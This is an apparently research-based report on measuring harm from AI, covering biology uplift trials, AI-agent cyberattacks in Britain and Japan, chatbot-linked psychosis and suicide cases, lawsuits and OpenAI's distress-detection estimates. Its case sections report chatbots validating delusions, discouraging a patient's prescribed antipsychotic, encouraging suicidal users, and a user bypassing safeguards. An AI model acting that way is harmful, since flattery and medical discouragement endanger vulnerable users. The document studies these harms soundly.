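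Victims usually know even less. They can see the requests that reached their systems and what the intruder did there, but a break-in through a forgotten password looks much the same whether a person or a program found the password. Very fast and persistent probing may suggest an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. Better evidence comes from the attackers' servers, if investigators can get into them.

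### Trials with volunteers in biology

Researchers can create the missing comparison group by giving volunteers a safe version of a dangerous task and allowing only some of them to use AI. Most of these trials concern biological weapons, because a successful attack could kill many people.

The first trials tested planning on paper. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported that teams playing attackers did not produce significantly better plans with a language model than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students' answers 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

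Later trials by Anthropic gave mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3, and a 2025 laboratory trial with only eight people that found no evidence of uplift. But in a 2025 trial of newer models, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and those with the less capable Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

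Two larger studies came out in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

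In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory, without instruction, on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

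Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6 percent). The easiest of those tasks was completed by 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the main comparison provides little evidence about uplift. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

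Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks, using a method they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI having no effect or slightly reducing the novices' chances of success, but they make it unlikely that AI tripled those chances.

Newer trials do not necessarily provide better evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 people spent five hours writing a plan with either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. This comparison suits the developer's main question, which was whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available. The developer also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial cannot show this because nobody worked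 without AI. Similar scores could mean that both models helped a lot or that neither did.

### Why the trials disagree

The type of task is a more likely reason for the difference between the two large studies than the age of the models. Someone who gets a good answer from a model can submit it in a written test, but a laboratory worker still has to carry out the instructions, notice mistakes and recover from them. The age of the models cannot explain much of the difference because both studies used models from around mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

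Some of Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices might have done better by copying the models' answers. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no more successful at the easiest core task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

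High scores on knowledge tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, it was still unclear whether this ability would help a novice in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly uses the term "real uplift" only for improvements in what a person can do.

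A model's ability also matters. Anthropic's 2025 trial found more uplift from Opus 4 than from the less capable Sonnet 4. Comparing models within one trial is better than comparing separate trials from different years, but small groups can still produce large ratios by chance. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

The effect of a participant's skill is harder to predict, because a novice has more to learn but an expert can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate estimates for lone attackers, organised groups, insiders and states, and warns against directly comparing written tests with laboratory trials. States may gain proportionally less because they are already capable, but even a small improvement could matter more when they have specialists and advanced equipment.

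An uplift ratio measured on novices cannot give the total risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of carrying out a deadly attack from one in a million to four in a million. That is a fourfold uplift, but if 10,000 novices tried, it would add only 0.03 expected attacks. If AI raised a skilled team's chance from 10 to 12 percent, the uplift would be only 1.2-fold, but across ten such teams it would add 0.2 expected attacks, more than six times as many.

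### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has much more evidence from real attacks. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent program was Artex, which runs AI agents that look for ways into a computer system. Companies use such software to test their own defences.

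The NCSC found no new weaknesses among those the attackers exploited, and judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It still described the result as an uplift. The agents were faster and cheaper than people working without the software, searched more thoroughly, and learned immediately from failed attempts. The uplift comes from the volume of work agents can do. They could find an old access key that a company had left exposed for years without harm because no attacker had the patience to look for it.

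Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual review, software makers were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements can both be true if investigators needed several weeks to recognise what had begun in September, which would show that detection can lag even when a harm is frequent.

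AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks stays the same, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The recorded number may also rise because investigators have become better at recognising AI tools, which are currently easy to detect. To find out whether AI is causing additional harm, researchers need the total number of attacks as well as the number involving AI.

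### Japan's 830 breach reports

Japan has published such a total for data breaches. Businesses there must report a breach of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

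In October the commission received 52 reports a day, compared with 10 in September and fewer than 7 in spring. At September's rate, it would have received about 160 reports in 16 days instead of 830. If the reports were independent, the standard deviation would be about 13, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

But the reports are not independent, because many companies may use the same online service and report the same attack. If every attack led to ten reports, the standard deviation would be about 40, and the rise would still be more than 16 times that. The increase in reports is real, but the increase in attacks may be much smaller.

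In November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each affected company had filed its own report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received in total between April 1 and October 16.

AI's share of the rise is much harder to establish. The strongest direct evidence comes from the attackers' equipment. The security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found Artex on infrastructure that attackers had used against Japanese companies. It linked one system to about 20 targets and found six more sets of infrastructure that used AI, according to EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026). Eight companies had disclosed leaks in September or October. That is about 1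 percent of the 830 breaches, but AI could have been involved in more, since nobody has investigated the rest as closely.

Another investigation suggests much wider use. JPCERT/CC, a Japanese centre that coordinates responses to cyberattacks, worked with foreign security firms and found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October. Most of them hosted programs such as Artex, and one contained traces of a programming tool linked to Anthropic's AI, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). But the servers were searching for weaknesses worldwide, and nobody has matched them to the 830 reports. JPCERT/CC also began investigating in early October, which may partly explain why the activity appears to start then. Uneven camera coverage created a similar false pattern in the Shuttle's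 foam losses.

The 830 reports could have many other causes. Anderson, O'Neill and Gale (2026), in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses*, quote a security researcher who attributes many attacks to established Russian-speaking criminal groups. Japan's outdated computer systems also made it an attractive target before AI agents existed. Publicity may have led more companies to check their systems and discover old breaches. Flaws in the programming language PHP caused alarm too, but mostly in the second half of October, so they could explain the reports only if attackers already knew about them.

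These causes can also work together. Experts told Anderson and colleagues that AI agents made it easier for criminals to exploit the outdated systems and overcome the Japanese language barrier. If so, removing either AI or the outdated systems might prevent the same breach, so dividing the breaches into those caused by AI and those caused by poor security would be misleading.

To tell how much AI helps people cause harm, researchers would need to know how many attacks used AI and how many of those would have succeeded without it. Both numbers are unknown, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

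| Share of the 830 reports involving AI | Share of those that would not have occurred without AI | Reports that AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 17 |
| 50% | 20% | 83 |
| 50% | 80% | 332 |
| 90% | 80% | 598 |

Estimates of how many cyberattacks involve AI are easier to improve than estimates of how much AI helps the attackers. If investigators examined a random sample of 100 reports, they could estimate the share with traces of AI to within about ten percentage points. They would still miss AI use that left no traces. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) could not classify the trend in cyberattacks from public data, and points out that failed attacks go unreported. To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers would need a comparison, such as a trial in which security testers try to enter the same systems with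 and without AI.

### Attacks too rare to count

Cyberattacks happen so often that a government can notice a change within weeks, even if it cannot say what caused it. Investigators might find the cause of a biological attack with mass casualties, since they would probably devote enormous effort to it and might recover the attacker's computer, but such attacks are too rare to show whether the risk has changed.

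There is no public record of an AI-assisted attack of this kind in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This suggests only that the rate of such attacks is not very high. If they occurred independently at an average of 0.75 a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of four years without one.

Even much lower rates of attack would be alarming. Suppose the risk of a mass-casualty biological attack was 1 percent a year before AI, and AI has raised it to 3 percent. The chance of four years without an attack would be 96 percent at the lower rate and 89 percent at the higher one. Four quiet years are only about 1.1 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it tripled the risk, so they are very weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. At these rates, it would take about 150 years without an attack for the evidence to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1.

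The Shuttle's safe landings after losing foam were similarly weak evidence of safety. But the Shuttle's design changed slowly, so evidence from old flights remained partly relevant. AI developers release new models every few months, so a year without an attack using old models is weak evidence about the next model.

Better data might come only after people had died. If an attack would kill a million people, an increase in its annual probability from 1 to 3 percent would mean 20,000 more expected deaths a year. Governments and companies therefore have to decide on safeguards using indirect evidence, such as trials, tests of models and what is known about past attackers. Trials can show whether AI improves the chance of success at a task, but not how many people will attempt an attack or whether AI will encourage more of them to try.

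### Have people overstated or understated uplift?

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that some people have overstated how much AI helps people cause harm. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before the trial expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. They were this low even though participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Real attackers would have to obtain equipment and materials themselves and combine the steps into a single project.

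Written tests can also exaggerate the danger. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on Zhang and colleagues' study, argues that the study's main claim goes beyond its evidence because most of the tasks were too harmless to reveal much about bioweapons. In cybersecurity, the NCSC has found that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

There are also good reasons to think the trials understate uplift. The laboratory participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. They were also beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work themselves and let experts test many more designs than before. A trial in which novices ask a chatbot for advice cannot measure either effect.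 Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

Above all, the models tested are old. In December 2026, the NCSC issued a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*, after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Test results are probably a better guide to real ability in hacking than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack without a person doing physical work. They are much weaker evidence of whether newer models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

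The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices little uplift in laboratory work, although there may have been a modest effect. It does not settle the question for skilled people or for the models of late 2026. But if researchers could dismiss every result showing little uplift because the models were old, no trial could ever count against the claim of large uplift. They could test that claim by repeating the laboratory trial with current models, more participants and a separate group with laboratory experience.

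## Case reports and lawsuits

Researchers can ask volunteers to attempt a harmless version of a laboratory task, but they cannot ethically try to cause psychosis or a suicidal crisis. Most public evidence linking chatbots to these outcomes therefore comes from individual cases. Doctors have described a few patients in medical journals, relatives have written to support groups, and families have sued chatbot companies.

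### A manic episode with a transcript

One unusually well-documented case concerns a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, whose partner and friend brought him to a UK emergency department. About a week earlier he had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Since then he had slept about five hours in six nights and had talked intensively with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He believed his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it.

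The patient later gave his doctors a transcript, which Shah and Morrin (2026) analysed in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it mostly encouraged him, with replies such as "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked about mania, it suggested that people with mania usually lack insight, while he was showing strength by asking for help. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug at first, citing the chatbot's advice.

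The doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic features, brought on by drugs. Shah and Morrin considered the drugs the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Lack of sleep can also trigger mania, and the patient had gambling debts, stress at work and a bereavement a few years earlier.

The conversation in the transcript began after he took the drugs, so it did not lead him to take them, although he may have had other conversations that the doctors never saw. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot made the episode worse or longer. Doctors who suspect that a medicine is causing a side effect often stop the medicine and see whether the patient improves. This patient did improve after his care plan banned ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping again, taking olanzapine and no longer using drugs. Making these changes together was good care, but it means that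 nobody can credit the recovery to any one of them.

The chatbot is a more plausible cause of his refusal of olanzapine than of his mania, but the evidence for this is also mixed. He stopped taking the drug again during a later stay in a private hospital, after he had agreed to restrict his chatbot use, so he might have refused it in the emergency department even without the chatbot.

A case like this can raise a safety signal by giving other doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbots. The transcript also makes one mechanism believable, in which a person with growing delusions asks for reassurance and the chatbot gives it at any hour. But a single case can't rule out the other causes, and similar causes often appear in other cases. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate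 with her dead brother through a chatbot. She too had been short of sleep, and she was taking prescription stimulants, which can occasionally cause psychosis. The researchers also point out that illness and heavy chatbot use may each make the other worse.

Some cases are easier to explain. Shah and Morrin mention a patient who became psychotic after consuming bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis, and they can measure bromide in the blood. It is uncertain what the chatbot advised and whether he would have tried bromide without it.

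Case reports also can't establish a rate. About 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 25 in every 100,000 of them developed psychosis each year, which is close to the rate in the general population, there would be 225,000 new cases a year, or more than 4,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Even a few hundred published cases can't show that the true number is higher, and they can't rule it out either, because most cases never reach a journal.

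### 185 reports to a support group

The largest collection of such accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group that asked people to describe mental health harm they linked to chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the responses that arrived between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 185 accounts, 95 from the affected people themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. The median age of those affected was 35, and 68 percent had used ChatGPT.

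Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. In 50 of these, the chatbot had apparently validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, which Morrin and colleagues suggest may reflect sycophancy. More than half of all accounts mentioned isolation, a third a broken relationship and a fifth a hospital admission. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

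The raters often disagreed about what they were reading. For delusions, they chose the same one of four ratings (present, possible, not mentioned or explicitly absent) in 71 percent of accounts, and a third rater settled the rest. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For delusions it was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39 percent agreement. It was also 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Raters agreed perfectly about deaths by suicide, but kappa was only 0.35 for whether the person had developed a new mental illness. This last judgement matters a great deal for determining what the chatbot caused, because worsening an existing illness is a different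 danger from making a healthy person ill.

The form may have influenced the results. It asked relatives and friends whether the person had expressed a belief that the AI was conscious, alive or real. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme, appearing in 46 percent of second-hand accounts but 17 percent of first-hand ones. The form did not ask relatives about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure for previous mental illness, 32 percent, is probably too low. Among people who described their own experience, it was 55 percent.

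Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection. Nobody verified the accounts or diagnoses, people chose whether to respond, and the researchers had not fixed their hypotheses before the data were collected. An outcome that an account doesn't mention may still have occurred. The researchers did not check chat logs, so the 50 cases of validation rest on people's descriptions of conversations. The researchers also have competing interests on both sides, since two have received funding from OpenAI for other work and a third runs the support group.

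These accounts could still help someone design a safety test. Only 64 of the 185 accounts gave a length of chatbot use, but their median was 12 months, which suggests that a test lasting a few messages could miss problems that develop slowly. The harm itself may have taken less than a year to develop, since many people had probably used the chatbot for months without trouble.

### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

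Only 86 accounts gave the month in which the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The timing does not establish that these changes caused the cluster of cases, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and several other explanations fit the same dates.

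OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million in October, so the number of cases would have doubled even if the risk to each user had stayed the same. News stories about "AI psychosis" also multiplied that summer and may have led people to recognise a problem, blame a chatbot for it or find the support group.

The survey's dates could also make a steady number of new cases each month look like a surge in mid-2025. The form opened in August 2025, when people whose troubles had begun that spring or summer were probably the most likely to be looking for help. Those who had fallen ill in 2023 might have recovered or lost interest, and many who fell ill in January 2026 would not have responded before data collection ended in early February.

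Better data could separate these explanations, because they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The flattering update | A jump in cases per user within days of the release, mainly among people using that version, and a fall after its withdrawal |
| Memory of earlier conversations | A lasting rise among people who had the feature switched on |
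| Growth in use | More cases, but the same number per user |
| Publicity | More reports after major news stories, including reports of older cases |
| Timing of the survey | A different peak in a survey that opened at another time |

Researchers would need the date each harm began, the date of each report, the version of the chatbot and the number of people using it. The survey provides only some of these dates, and OpenAI holds much of the rest.

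### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawyers can force companies to hand over such records, and a court has to decide about one particular person. The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

The fullest official account is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on the companies' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order does not establish them as facts. Garcia alleged that her son began using the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. She said he withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. According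 to her complaint, a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, because nobody had told the therapist about Character.AI. Doctors can't record an exposure they don't know about.

His parents confiscated his phone on February 23. Five days later he found it and wrote to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, with whom he felt he had fallen in love. He asked what she would do if he could "come home" to her right away, and the chatbot asked him to. He died soon afterwards. The messages did not explicitly mention suicide, so a filter for such words might have missed them. They show what he read just before his death, but not whether he had already decided to die when he picked up the phone.

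On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

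The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning covers the cause of the conversations, but a jury would still have had to decide whether the boy would have lived if an age check had kept him off the app. The companies had not yet had to present evidence on that question. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

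In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case before it reached a jury, along with several others from Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the terms were not public and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

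### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions for harming himself, according to a case summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. They sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

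The parents' complaint relies heavily on the chat logs and OpenAI's monitoring. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, yet the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

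If the figures are correct, the flags are strong evidence that OpenAI could have recognised the danger. They are much weaker evidence of what caused Adam's death, because they could have detected a danger that ChatGPT didn't cause. The number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide is also ambiguous, since it would include messages urging him to get help. To judge ChatGPT's influence, a jury would need to read the conversations in order and see how Adam and ChatGPT responded to each other.

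OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its formal answer of November 2025, the company argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that he bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms. It also claimed that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Earlier suicidal thoughts would make it less likely that ChatGPT created the risk, but they would not rule out an effect, since a chatbot could be especially dangerous to someone already vulnerable. The reported rulings in the case concern procedure, and no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused the death.

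### What a plaintiff has to prove

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) suggests that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably turn on causation. The basic legal test is whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct. In a lawsuit over a chatbot, the comparison is usually with a safer version of the product, because the plaintiff objects to a particular defect. Adam's parents might therefore need to show that he would have lived if OpenAI had ended the conversations, rather than if ChatGPT had never existed.

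The but-for test works poorly when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause. Many courts therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor". In California, this means that the conduct contributed more than trivially to the harm, though it need not have been the only cause. California juries must still normally reject a claim if the same harm would have happened without that conduct, except in cases like the two fires. This can be hard to judge. In the case of the man with mania, the drugs and lack of sleep might have been enough without the chatbot.

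Suicide raises a further difficulty because courts have traditionally treated it as an intervening act that breaks the chain between a defendant's negligence and a death. A California appeal court recognized one exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), holding that a negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable suicidal impulse. The defendant was not liable for negligence if the person understood the act and could have resisted the impulse. A long transcript may help psychiatrists judge someone's state of mind, but the ability to resist is hard to infer from text alone.

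When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the causal chain from the chatbot to the victim includes the attacker's decision. A woman who sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

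In civil cases, a plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some US courts have accepted a relative risk above 2 as meeting this standard, although the attributable fraction is not the probability that the exposure caused a particular person's harm. Even when judges apply the standard correctly, it can produce the wrong number of successful claims. Suppose 100 families bring similar claims, and a chatbot caused 30 of the deaths, but nobody can tell which. Each claim is only 30 percent likely to be true, so all 100 families should lose. If the chatbot caused 60 of the deaths, all 100 should win. The number of successful lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people a product has harmed.

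### The cases pending in late 2026

In February 2026 a California court assigned 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine, to one judge in San Francisco (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Only two of the eight cases in the original request involved minors, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Four claimed that OpenAI had broken a state law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could take years.

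One of the new cases is Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and the police found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI cannot point to an earlier illness, as it did in Adam Raine's case. But the lack of another known cause is only weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. In a 2018 study of 27 states, the CDC found that 54 percent of people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition.

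Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also object to its collection of children's data. A state can often win a deceptive marketing case without proving that the product injured a particular person. A victory for the states might therefore change how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT without establishing whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

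By early December 2026, there was no public record of a court finding a chatbot company liable for a user's suicide or psychosis, or of a court clearing one after a full trial on causation. The cases are too recent for the lack of a verdict to count as evidence for either side.

### What lawsuits can uncover

Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI days to hand over to a woman's lawyers the chat logs of a former boyfriend she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Researchers seldom see a named person's conversations, let alone alongside medical records and family members' testimony. Lawyers may also obtain internal safety tests, warnings from employees and records of safeguards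 a company considered and rejected. Such documents could show which version of a model someone used and whether the company had seen the same behaviour before.

Discovery also lets companies look for other causes in a plaintiff's life. In similar lawsuits against social media companies, the two sides disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. This evidence is painful to collect, but without it a jury might blame a product for harm that something else caused.

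Even complete discovery in 50 cases would not show how common the harm is, because lawyers choose cases in which something terrible happened and a chatbot seemed to play a part. Much of the evidence may also stay secret, since courts often let companies keep internal documents confidential.

A settlement usually ends a lawsuit before anyone rules on the evidence. It is also little evidence of what the company believes about the case. Suppose a company thinks a trial would cost it $3 million in legal fees, plus a 10 percent chance of losing another $50 million. Its expected cost is $8 million, so it would save money by settling for $6 million even though it thinks it would probably win. A family with a strong case might accept the same offer to avoid years of litigation and having a child's messages read in public.

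## Conversation logs, health records and incident counts

Other records cover far more people than lawsuits do. AI companies can search millions of conversations, hospitals can search their patients' notes, and several organisations collect news reports of AI failures. These records can yield a rate or a trend, but readers can easily mistake either for a measure of the harm chatbots cause.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

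OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so these groups contain roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

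The estimates count signs of distress in conversations, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan may have made it long before, and the conversation may have helped, hurt or made no difference. Some users would show signs of psychosis even if ChatGPT harmed nobody, because psychosis already occurs in the general population.

A weekly share also can't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly figure would be 0.07 percent if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but 3.6 percent if they were different people each week.

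OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, and reported that the update had reduced failures. A failure here means a reply that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, which is a much broader category than a dangerous reply. The size of the improvement depended on which conversations OpenAI used and who judged them:

| Type of conversation | Fall in failures in ordinary use | Fall on hard tests scored by software | Fall on hard tests judged by clinicians |
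|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while in the other two columns the baseline is the GPT-5 of August 2025. The replies were hard to judge, and clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

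### Why most alarms can be false

Software that looks for a rare condition can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 0.07 percent of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a detector catches 95 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the result would be:

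| | Showing signs | Not showing signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 9,993 | 10,658 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 989,307 | 989,342 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 665 of the 10,658 flagged users, or 6 percent, would really be showing signs. Counting every flagged user as affected would give an estimate of 1.07 percent of users, 15 times the true share.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. To catch a useful share of the worrying conversations, it has to accept some false alarms. Its announcement doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't tell how much false alarms affect the 0.07 percent. If OpenAI had published the two numbers, anyone could correct the flagged share with a standard formula:

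true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

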